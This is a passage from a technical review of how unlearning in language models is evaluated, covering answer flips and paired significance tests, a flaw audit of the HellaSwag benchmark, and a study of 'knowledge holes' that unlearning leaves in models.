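| WinoGrande | 66.5 | +0.5 | 62 | 68 | 10.3% |
| Mean | 66.6 | −0.2 | | | 7.6% |

The five-task average fell by 0.2 points, which most unlearning papers would report as no loss. On average across the tasks, though, 7.6% of the answers flipped. On PIQA, both models answered 1,419 questions correctly, but the unlearned model missed 56 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 56 that the original had missed.

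Accuracy only loosely limits such changes. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), another study of compression, proves that equal accuracy does not guarantee the same answers. If two models each score 70%, their correct answers must overlap on at least 40% of the questions, but they could disagree on all of the other 60%.

Losing 56 correct answers and gaining 56 others leaves a model's skill unchanged if the questions are interchangeable samples of that skill, but if each question tests a separate piece of knowledge, the gains don't make up for the losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) argues that facts are separate in this way, since knowing one American president does not compensate for forgetting another. The argument applies better to ARC, which tests facts about science, than to WinoGrande, where each sentence is mainly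 an example of the same kind of reasoning.

### A standard error from the flips

The flip counts also give a more accurate standard error. Suppose that, out of $N$ questions, $b$ answers went from right to wrong and $c$ went from wrong to right. Each question has a value of 1 if its answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The drop in accuracy is the mean of these values, $(b-c)/N$.

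The squared value is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so the mean square is $(b+c)/N$. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, and dividing by $N$ and taking the square root gives the standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

When the losses and gains nearly balance, the standard error is close to $\sqrt{b+c}/N$. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, affect it only through $N$.

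Suppose a model answers 1,400 of 2,000 questions correctly before unlearning and 1,370 afterwards, a drop of 1.5 points. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 1.46 points, so the drop is about one standard error and looks like noise. Now suppose 90 answers went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{150-0.45}/2000$, or 0.61 points, so the same drop is about 2.5 standard errors.

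McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, uses the same counts. If unlearning had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of 90 or more losses among 150 flips would be about 0.9%.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted McNemar's test to compressed language models. They calculate that when accuracy is around 50% and about 10% of answers flip, the unpaired formula overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In one test, a compressed Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.79 points over several benchmarks. The drop was not significant using the unpaired error, but the paired test showed that chance would produce such lopsided flips only about 1 time in 60,000. They could detect drops as small as 0.3 points.

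Kübler and colleagues also dispute Dutta and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that the 0 to 2% range is arbitrary and that many drops within it are clear evidence of damage once the error is calculated properly. The 4-bit Llama model's result on HellaSwag supports them, since its drop of 1.1 points is about five paired standard errors. The PIQA result supports Dutta and colleagues, since no test of accuracy, however precise, can detect changed answers that leave the accuracy the same.

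The five-task average fell by 0.2 points, which is well within chance because its paired standard error is about 0.3 points. The average does not show the individual flips or the clear loss on HellaSwag, most of which is offset by small gains on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, neither distinguishable from chance. A researcher with the flip counts should test each task as well as the average.

### What produces flips

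Gains nearly balance losses even though a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and even though a wrong answer on a four-option question can change to another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers changing more easily than right ones. They measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options and found that it was smaller on average when the top option was wrong.

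On MMLU, the original Llama-2-70B-chat answered about 63% of the questions correctly, or 6,317 of every 10,000. Their 4-bit compressed version changed 5.0% of those right answers, a loss of about 320. It also changed 13.2% of the 3,683 wrong answers, about 490, and roughly half of those became right. Switching at random among the three other options would have corrected only a third. The gains of about 240 offset most of the losses, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

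Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied the same mechanism one token at a time, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio counted the positions at which its most probable next token was different. The share of such positions closely followed the total variation between the two models, defined at each position as

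$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_v\left|p(v)-q(v)\right|$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token $v$. This measures how much probability has moved from some tokens to others. The typical ratio between the flip rate and the average total variation was 1.05, so moving 5% of the probability changed the top token at about 5% of positions.

Most of these flips come from near-ties, where a small shift can put the second token ahead. In these cases, compression narrowed the gap between the two tokens about as often as it widened it. Quantization, parameter removal and random noise produced nearly the same number of flips for the same amount of change. This suggests that compression acts much like a random disturbance, at least on individual tokens.

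Gradient ascent and NPO push the model away from the forget set, and that push could also affect other text. An unlearned model might then lose many more correct answers than it gains, or change its answers more often on questions that resemble the forget set. Felicio's ratio of 1.05 also does not carry over to benchmark flips, because it concerns next-token choices, while an answer to a HellaSwag question depends on the combined probabilities of many tokens.

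Some answers flip even when nobody has changed the model. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions can slightly alter the result. Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when it processes a question in a batch with different ones. A researcher can measure how often this happens by running the original model twice under different conditions. If those two runs differ on 2% of the questions, and the original and unlearned models differ on 3%, unlearning probably didn't cause most of the flips.

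### Flips and written text

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter because models with many of them write worse text. They tested the compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with free-form answers, which GPT-4 graded out of ten. The original Llama-2-70B-chat scored 7.43. The five compressed versions with many flips scored between 6.80 and 7.06.

They also checked the replies of two compressed versions by hand. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit model included some from 1954. It also ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence. They selected ten such cases from about 30 with similar problems, and they acknowledge that their reading was subjective.

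The link is weaker in the other results. A 4-bit version of Llama-2-13B-chat flipped 8.1% of its MMLU answers, but its MT-Bench score rose from 6.52 to 6.81. Dutta and colleagues attribute gains like this in smaller models to noise in GPT-4's grading, and noise that large must affect the losses too. One 8-bit version of Llama-2-70B-chat flipped only 0.26% of its MMLU answers but still scored 0.2 points lower than the original on MT-Bench. Most of the versions with many flips dropped two to three times as much.

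So a high flip count is a reason to examine a model's writing, but it doesn't measure how bad the writing is. Dutta and colleagues call flips a warning that the model's behaviour has changed, and that change may or may not cause visible harm. They also say that accuracy may be enough when the model will be used for a task that closely resembles the benchmark.

### Showing that two models are equivalent

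An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference the researcher will ignore. The usual version is two one-sided tests, one against a loss larger than the margin and one against a gain larger than the margin. At the 5% level, the models pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

For the 4-bit Llama model, the interval for the change in the five-task average runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3. The model would pass with a margin of 1 point set in advance. But 7.6% of its answers changed and it clearly got worse on HellaSwag, so passing would show only that the average had changed little.

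Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions such a test needs. If a share $p_d$ of answers flips and the margin is $m$, the formula is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

The number of questions needed grows with the flip rate and with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Singh took typical flip rates from 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 695 questions on HellaSwag, 1,416 on WinoGrande and 2,164 on MMLU.

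Singh intends these numbers to give two models with equal true accuracy an 80% chance of passing, but they give only 60%, because the measured difference can fall outside the margin in either direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirements by about 39%, to roughly 960, 1,960 and 3,000 questions. WinoGrande's 1,267 questions are too few under either calculation, while HellaSwag has more than enough. HellaSwag also has the roughly 3,900 questions it would need for a 1-point margin.

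In the 1,707 comparisons, the typical share of flips was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of them, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance or released answers to the individual questions behind the claim.

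Singh also compared two ways of compressing a model to 4 bits. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the parameters. Changing only the passages in that sample reversed the ranking of the two methods in five of eight tests. A different forget set could similarly change the order of NPO and GradDiff.

Equivalence tests are rare in unlearning research. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses one and notes that unlearning papers usually judge similarity by inspection. Its margin of 5 percentage points was based on the variation between training runs. The same margin would be too wide for a task average, which starts only about 25 points above its floor.

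### Flips in unlearned models

The evidence on changed answers in common-sense benchmarks comes from studies of compression, not unlearning. Jang et al., Eldan and Russinovich, and Feng et al. reported accuracy but not how many answers changed. A 2-point drop in accuracy means that at least 2% of answers changed, but the real number could be several times higher.

Harmon and colleagues studied a case closer to unlearning, models that had been trained further. They counted losses and gains separately on 12 benchmarks for nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Additional training on a specialised subject such as code or mathematics caused low to moderate losses across many subjects, with few gains. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also caused low to moderate losses, the largest in culture and general knowledge, but brought considerable gains in mathematics.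 Unlike in the compression results, the losses and gains did not simply balance.

They also correct their counts for lucky guesses. On questions with $k$ options, they estimate the share of answers that would go from right to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. The first factor estimates how many questions the model originally guessed correctly, and the second is the chance of a wrong answer after training. This assumes that the model makes a fresh, independent guess each time. The assumption is at least plausible in their experiments, where models wrote out their answers and chose words partly at random.

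The correction does not suit option scoring, in which even an unsure model picks the same option every time unless its probabilities change. On HellaSwag, where Llama-2-13B-chat scored 79.6%, the formula predicts that 1.4% of answers would be lost by chance and another 1.4% gained, but Dutta and colleagues found a compressed version of the model in which only 0.14% of answers flipped in total. Applying the correction to an unlearning study that uses option scoring could therefore hide real losses.

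A few unlearning studies compare individual answers, though on other kinds of questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) asked models about facts close to the forgotten ones, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options, and recorded how each answer changed. Most answers stayed the same, but the unlearning methods caused different kinds of changes, such as from "yes" to "unknown". Some unlearned models also gave replies outside these options, a failure that option scoring would have hidden.

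*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copyright in English and Dutch, compares a fine-tuned model's score on each question before and after NPO, for both the forget and retain sets. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, applies McNemar's test to retain-set queries to look for unintended damage. It also adjusts for the number of tests, because about one test in twenty will look significant at the 5% level even when nothing has changed.

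Counting flips on the usual benchmarks would take almost no extra computation if a study already evaluates the original and unlearned models on the same questions. The Harness records whether each answer is correct, and Kübler and colleagues have released a script that runs their paired test on its output.

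## What the questions test: an audit of HellaSwag

Flip counts measure how many answers changed, but not what a model had to understand to get them right. On HellaSwag, a model can often pick the true ending without seeing the opening it is supposed to complete. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, measured how often this happens. They also looked for faults in all 10,042 questions that researchers use for testing, and traced many of those faults to how the benchmark was built.

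### False endings that fooled a 2018 model

HellaSwag is the successor to SWAG, a benchmark in which a model chooses the next caption of a video. A small language model wrote SWAG's false endings. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, soon scored 86.7% after training on SWAG questions, but it had mostly learned to tell machine-written text from human text. When Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

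HellaSwag used a better text generator and a stricter filter than SWAG. OpenAI's original GPT generated the false endings, and BERT-Large was the classifier used to detect them. On video captions, the filtering reduced BERT-Large's accuracy to roughly chance. With SWAG's older generator, the same filter had never reduced it below about 75%. The WikiHow endings are two sentences long, which leaves more room for mistakes in the generated text, and BERT-Large could still pick the human ending about 40% of the time.

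People also found the video questions hard at first, getting only 60% right. Several rounds of human checks raised that to 94%.

Zellers and colleagues wanted false endings that people would find ridiculous but that the best models of the time could not detect, so the second condition may not hold for later models. They warned that future models might answer correctly only by picking up on spurious patterns.

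### The faults and how often they occur

Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, check every question for a list of faults. They told it which ending was meant to be correct.

| Fault | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar or spelling error in the opening | 30.9% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
| Grammar or spelling error in the true ending | 24.1% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
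| Grammar or spelling error in a false ending | 68.6% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Incoherent opening | 4.0% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Incoherent true ending | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| True ending makes no sense after the opening | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Garbled or nonsensical false ending | 85.1% | 67.8% | 93.3% |
| More than one ending fits | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
| A false ending fits best | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
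| Ethical concerns, such as violent content | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% |

One false ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. A question counts towards the 85.1% if it has even one ending like this. If the true ending makes no sense, the question may have no good option.

Some of these rates are much more reliable than others. Two people checked 100 of the questions, and on grammar Gemini agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. On nonsensical false endings, Gemini agreed with one person on 79% of questions and with the other on 47%, while the two people agreed with each other on only 40%, so the 85.1% rate depends heavily on what counts as nonsense. The 8.0% rate for equally good endings is even less reliable, because any two judges' lists of such endings hardly overlapped. The judges mostly agreed on which ending was best, so the great majority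 of the official answers are probably right.

Errors can make a question harder or easier, depending on where they are. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, got 62% of all questions right, but 52% when the true ending had a grammar error and 65% when a false ending had one. These figures imply that it got about 55% right when no false ending had an error. Part of the 10-point gap between 65% and 55% arises because WikiHow questions have more of these errors and are also easier for every model tested.

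The length of the endings also matters. In half the questions, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the true ending was the longest and 59% when it was not. Its overall score of 62% implies that the true ending is the longest in about a quarter of the questions, as expected by chance, so a preference for long endings changes which questions the model gets right more than how many.

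### Removing the opening

Chizhov and colleagues tested how much the opening contributes by deleting it, along with the activity label, and having ten models choose among the endings alone. Eight of the models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and two had 32 billion. All ten chose by option scoring, with the log-probability averaged over tokens. The two large models also took the test by writing the number of their chosen ending.

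The last column gives the share of questions on which the model chose the same ending, right or wrong, with and without the opening.

| Model | Accuracy with the opening | Accuracy without it | Same ending chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66% | 48% | 69% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 69% | 52% | 71% |
| Granite 3.1 1B | 62% | 47% | 72% |
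| Pythia 1B | 45% | 37% | 71% |
| Pleias 1.0 1B | 41% | 34% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 42% | 32% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, writing its answer | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, writing its answer | 86% | 50% | 50% |

On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same. The results were similar when filler text beginning "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" replaced the opening, so they were not just an effect of missing text.

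Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the opening plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, which is too strong. Even if Llama 3.2 1B's two sets of answers were unrelated, about 36% would match. An ending can also be both the most natural on its own and the best fit for the opening, in which case a model that used the opening properly would choose it whether or not the opening was shown.

The accuracy figures are better evidence. Llama 3.2 1B scored 37 points above guessing with the opening and 22 points above guessing without it, so it kept about 60% of its margin. Most of the other models kept between 55% and 67%.

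All ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without seeing the opening, whereas ten people guessing independently at random would all be right on about one question in a million. At least one model was right on 75% of the questions, which is not evidence of a flaw because at least one of the ten guessers would be right on 94%.

The models might have seen the questions during training and memorised the answers. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the models also repeated many of their wrong choices, and memorising the right answers wouldn't explain that.

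### Guessing the missing question

An earlier study, *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024), tested memorisation more directly. It gave four open models a few solved examples and asked them to answer HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU questions by letter, from the options alone. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a program that always gives the most common letter. The largest Llama 2 model had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, which was 33 points above that baseline.

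They then gave the models each question with either four copies of the right option or four blanks. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could answer, and none did much better than the baseline.

It is less clear what the models do instead. Balepur and colleagues asked them to infer the missing question from the options and then answer it, which worked about as well as answering directly. The researchers examined 43 ARC questions that Llama 2 got right this way, and in 42% the invented question meant the same as the real one. Success without the question can therefore reflect knowledge and some reasoning rather than a shortcut, since a model needs both to work out what someone probably asked.

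Chizhov and colleagues did not audit ARC, but newer models can also score above chance on it when given the answer options without the questions. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found this even when "I don't know" was one of the options.

The audit also tested Gemma 3 12B on WinoGrande, PIQA and Global PIQA, a multilingual counterpart of PIQA, to see how grammar errors affect accuracy. WinoGrande's errors are all in the sentences, not the options, and they make the questions harder. On PIQA, accuracy was higher when the wrong solution contained an error, but also when the right one did. Errors in the two solutions often occur together, so this result doesn't show that the model used bad grammar to rule out wrong solutions.

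WinoGrande's paired sentences also give some protection against answering without the context, because a model that picked the same name for both sentences in a pair would get one right and the other wrong. Balepur and colleagues recommend this format for new benchmarks.

### A cleaned subset

The first version of the audit came with *GoldenSwag* (2025), a corrected subset of HellaSwag from PleIAs, the company where most of the auditors work. The auditors removed questions with ungrammatical text, doubtful answers, ethical problems or endings of very different lengths. They also removed every question that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the opening. This left 1,525 questions, 15% of the original set.

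On this subset, the small models scored lower than on the full benchmark and the large ones scored higher. Without the openings, the small models scored below chance. This result is partly circular, because the auditors had removed the questions that these models could answer without the opening. Models not used to select the questions would give a fairer test.

The subset also makes measurements of unlearning less precise. At 60% accuracy, its standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for the full set. The latest version of the audit leaves the subset out and offers BenCheck, a program that runs similar checks on other benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (2026) is a related toolkit that uses language models to flag shortcuts and writing errors. It also looks for questions that may have leaked into training data.

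### Changing what the question asks

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding in a different way, by keeping the situation and changing the question. It tests 41 models on seven variants of each of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese. Some variants only reword the text. Others ask for the reason behind an action, give the ending and ask for the opening, or change the opening so that a different ending becomes correct.

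People did about equally well on the English originals (95.6%) and the variants (96.0%), but GPT-4o fell from 88.6% to 70.2% and Llama 3 8B from 66.3% to 40.2%.

Plain rewording lowered scores only slightly. The models did worst on variants with a negation, averaging 9%, where guessing would give 25%. In these, "she will" becomes "she will not", so the least plausible ending becomes the right answer, and the original right ending stays in the list as a wrong one. Scoring that far below chance means the models kept choosing endings that would have suited the question without "not".

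The scoring method probably accounts for some of this. The open models answered by option scoring, which picks the most probable text. An absurd ending may remain improbable after "will not" even if the model has processed the negation.

Llama 3 8B got both the original question and the variant right in 27.3% of cases. If the two results were unrelated, the figure would be 26.6%. So getting an original question right barely predicted getting its variants right. This is an average over all seven kinds of variant, so an opposite pattern on negated questions could cancel out a close link on reworded ones.

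### What an unlearned model could lose unnoticed

If a model can choose an ending by how natural it sounds, its HellaSwag score could hold up even though it has become worse at understanding the opening. This is an inference from experiments on ordinary models. To see how large the effect could be, split the accuracy into two parts:

$$A = A_0 + U$$

Here $A_0$ is the accuracy without the opening and $U$ is the number of points the opening adds. For Llama 3.2 1B, $A_0$ is 47 and $U$ is 15.

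If unlearning destroyed the model's use of the opening and changed nothing else, HellaSwag accuracy would show a large drop of 15 points. An average over eight tasks would fall by only 1.9 points if the other seven scores stayed the same. If the model lost a fifth of $U$, HellaSwag accuracy would fall by 3 points and the average by 0.4, which is about half the unpaired standard error for Feng's eight tasks.

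Scores on the other tasks would probably fall if the model had become generally worse at reading. BoolQ offers only "yes" and "no", so without the question and passage a model can do no better than always answering yes. Damage to reading should therefore show up on BoolQ sooner than on HellaSwag, which is a reason to look at the tasks separately.

No unlearning study seems to have tested this inference by removing the openings. The closest evidence comes from *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which tested unlearned models on retained knowledge in several formats. Multiple-choice answers held up best and fill-in-the-blank answers worst. That fits the inference, but a simpler explanation is that recognising a fact is easier than recalling it.

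*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found signs of guessing on questions about cyberattacks, the material the model was meant to forget. An attack on the unlearned model raised its accuracy on 21 of 28 questions. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21 but only 14% of the other 7, so the model may have guessed some answers by length rather than recovered the knowledge. With so few questions, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

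Testing each question with its options in different orders does not solve the problem. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) counted only MMLU questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. This removes lucky guesses and answers that depend on a bias toward one letter. But a model that always chose the longest option would still pass every question whose right answer is the longest, because reordering the options doesn't change their lengths.

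### Does a before-and-after comparison cancel the flaws?

Unlearning researchers can reply that they don't need HellaSwag to measure common sense. They ask the model the same questions before and after unlearning, so a fault that affects both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. Chizhov and colleagues grant that HellaSwag still provides a useful signal for engineering.

The reply holds for faults that lower both models' scores by the same amount, such as a wrong official answer that neither model chooses. It also holds for severe damage. When gradient ascent severely damaged GPT-2 Large, HellaSwag accuracy fell from 36% to chance, because a model that cannot predict ordinary text also cannot tell a natural ending from a garbled one. If $A_0$ stays the same, any fall in the score equals the fall in $U$, so the comparison measures the damage correctly despite the flaws.

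But $A_0$ may not stay the same. For example, a model might score 62% with the openings and 47% without them before unlearning, then 60% and 49% afterward. The gain from reading the opening would shrink by more than a quarter, from 15 points to 11, but the model's HellaSwag score would fall by only 2 points because it had become better at spotting unnatural endings. Training on generic text, as in the Harry Potter study, might conceivably have this effect. The HellaSwag score fell by 2 points in that study too, and the published scores don't show whether $A_0$ or $U$ changed.

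The flaws also don't cancel out when researchers compare drops between different original models. With option scoring, the opening adds 22 points to Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy but 8 to Pythia 1B's. If a 4-point drop came entirely from worse use of the opening, Pythia would have lost half of that ability and Qwen less than a fifth.

Researchers could separate the two parts by running the original and unlearned models on HellaSwag with and without the openings. The extra test takes about 40,000 short passes through each model and needs no new questions.

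## Failures that stable benchmark scores did not show: the knowledge-holes study, 2025

Testing HellaSwag with and without its openings could show whether a model still uses them, but not whether it has lost knowledge of a subject that the benchmark never mentions. The Harry Potter model, for example, did worse on related fantasy subjects while its seven benchmark scores fell only slightly. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested four unlearned models on these questions and on standard benchmarks, including ARC-Easy.

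### What counts as a knowledge hole

Ko and colleagues define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The fourth condition distinguishes damage from successful unlearning. If the forget set contains a definition of COVID-19, a model that can no longer define the disease has lost what its developers meant to remove, even though asking for the definition is harmless.

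### Questions near the forget set, and questions found by search

Ko and colleagues made three of the models by training Mistral-7B-Instruct to forget 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons. The fourth was a published version of Zephyr-7B from which RMU had removed hazardous biological knowledge.

A language model picked keywords from each forget-set text and wrote a harmless "adjacent" question about each one. If the text explained how to build a pipe bomb, a question might be about how plumbers use pipes. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer. This left 161 of 200 questions for the harmful exchanges but only 105 of 1,000 for RMU, probably because RMU's biology texts contain a lot of ordinary science.

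To find "latent" questions, they used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Llama 2 to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge gave each question $q$ and reply $r$ a score $J(q,r)$ from 0 to 10. An invalid question earned 0, a valid question with a gibberish reply earned 10, and other replies earned more the worse they were. The full reward was

$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[J(q,r)+\lambda_1 N_{\text{words}}(q)+\lambda_2 N_{\text{meaning}}(q)\right]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_3 H$$

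The two $N$ terms reward questions that differ from earlier ones in wording and in meaning. Without them, the question writer could earn a high reward by repeating one successful question. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the question writer has drifted from its starting point, and $H$ measures how varied its choices are.

Ko and colleagues saved every question with a $J$ of 10, then filtered out invalid questions, overlaps with the forget set and near-duplicates. For RMU, this left 75 of the 1,627 saved questions. The other three models each ended up with 300 or 350.

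For the final results, GPT-4o mini graded the replies on a different scale, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. A score of 1 usually meant the reply was incomplete or gibberish.

### The results

The three methods used on the harmful exchanges build on gradient ascent or NPO. LLMU combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set and trains the model to give random, irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. Ko and colleagues trained each model until it gave no harmful help on any of the 50 prompts.

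Each cell shows the result before and after unlearning. "Lowest score" is the percentage of replies that scored 1.

| Measure | LLMU | GAKL | NPOGD | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, % | 79.9 → 69.2 | 79.9 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 77.0 | 81.3 → 81.2 |
| MMLU, % | 53.5 → 51.2 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 58.5 → 57.4 |
| TruthfulQA, % | 56.0 → 60.7 | 56.0 → 58.1 | 56.0 → 57.5 | 55.3 → 55.3 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 7.0 |
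| Adjacent questions, mean score | 7.3 → 3.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 7.8 → 4.5 |
| Adjacent questions, lowest score, % | 0 → 38.5 | 0 → 75.2 | 0 → 31.7 | 0 → 45.7 |
| Latent questions, mean score | 5.9 → 1.1 | 6.1 → 1.1 | 6.2 → 1.2 | 7.7 → 1.0 |
| Latent questions, lowest score, % | 0.3 → 89.4 | 0.6 → 89.4 | 1.0 → 82.3 | 0 → 98.7 |

RMU is the clearest case of damage that the benchmarks did not show. Its ARC-Easy score fell by 0.1 points, a net loss of a few questions out of 2,376, and its MMLU score fell by 1.1 points. Yet 48 of its 105 replies to adjacent questions got the lowest score.

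Ko and colleagues describe the changes in the other three models' benchmark scores as modest, but all three ARC-Easy scores fell by more than two unpaired standard errors. LLMU's fell by 10.7 points, which is more than eight standard errors and about a fifth of the original model's margin above chance. GAKL's fell by 7.4 points and NPOGD's by 2.9. A researcher who saw the LLMU and GAKL drops should have suspected serious damage.

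MMLU showed much weaker signs of the failures, and NPOGD's MMLU score even rose by 0.1 points. TruthfulQA showed no signs of them, but Ko and colleagues had used its questions as the retain set for these three models, so the gains are unsurprising.

ARC-Easy was less useful for judging how bad the damage was. LLMU's score dropped the most, but GAKL failed on about twice as many adjacent questions.

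The study includes only one of the usual common-sense benchmarks, ARC-Easy, so its results don't include a task average. On its own, LLMU's drop on ARC-Easy would lower an eight-task average by only 1.3 points.

### Why 98.7% is not an ordinary failure rate

Ko and colleagues kept latent questions because the unlearned model had failed them, so a high failure rate on them is almost guaranteed. GPT-4o mini gave 74 of the RMU model's 75 replies the lowest score on the final scale. This confirms that the search found real failures, but it doesn't show how often a user would encounter one.

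The search also lacks a control. Every model answers some questions badly, so the same search against the original model would probably have found failures too. Tests of LLMU partway through unlearning provide some evidence for this. At step 400, the model still gave harmful help on 54% of the prompts and answered adjacent questions almost as well as the original, but the search had already found questions on which the model averaged only 1.7.

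The adjacent questions are a fairer test because Ko and colleagues wrote them without reference to the unlearned model. They also used the same 161 questions for all three methods applied to the harmful exchanges, whereas each method had its own latent set. They recommend tests that adapt to each model, which makes sense for finding faults, but a shared set is better for ranking methods.

RMU's 45.7% failure rate comes from only 105 questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, and the real uncertainty may be larger if questions based on the same text tend to fail together. The adjacent questions were designed to be close to the forget set, so 45.7% is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

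### Local damage and broad damage

The latent questions are more useful for showing where each model fails. For RMU, they stayed close to the forget set, covering topics such as vaccines and virus detection. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, the RMU model wrote a string of disconnected words. The search could have moved to other subjects, since it started partly from general questions based on Wikipedia.

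The study found failures in the other three models on cooking, folklore, health and entertainment. Asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". All three failed a question about the best way to lose weight.

This probably explains the ARC-Easy results. RMU mostly damaged knowledge of a specialised part of biology, which school science exams rarely cover, while the other methods damaged the models more widely. But the adjacent questions also differ from ARC-Easy in requiring written answers, so Ko's results can't separate the effect of subject from that of format.

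The amount of damage also depends on when training stops. At step 600, the LLMU model gave harmful help on two of the 50 prompts (4%), and 0.6% of its replies to adjacent questions got the lowest score. By step 740, it gave no harmful help, but the share of adjacent replies with the lowest score had risen to 38.5%.

The damage also varies between runs. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, training all the model's parameters rather than a small added set. The mean score on adjacent questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 6.7 to 6.6. Three judge models gave similar results, so the choice of judge matters less than the training run.

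### Repairs that opened new holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the questions it failed. They tried both ordinary training on good answers and training to match the original model's predictions, then ran a new search for latent questions. The last three columns give the percentage of replies with the lowest score.

| Model | Harmful help, % of prompts | Adjacent questions | Latent questions used in the repair | Newly found latent questions |
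|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU before repair | 0 | 38.5 | not applicable | 89.4 |
| After ordinary training | 10 | 0 | 10.6 | 65.5 |
| After matching the original's predictions | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 |

The model predictably improved on the questions used in the repair, since it had just trained on them. Matching the original model's predictions largely reversed the unlearning, and the model again gave harmful help on 90% of the prompts.

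That nearly restored model is the closest the study comes to the missing control. The new search still found questions on which it averaged 2.3 out of 10, but only 15.0% of its replies got the lowest score. Some of the failures in the latent sets might therefore have occurred without unlearning, though the difference between 15.0% and 89.4% suggests that unlearning caused most of the severe ones.

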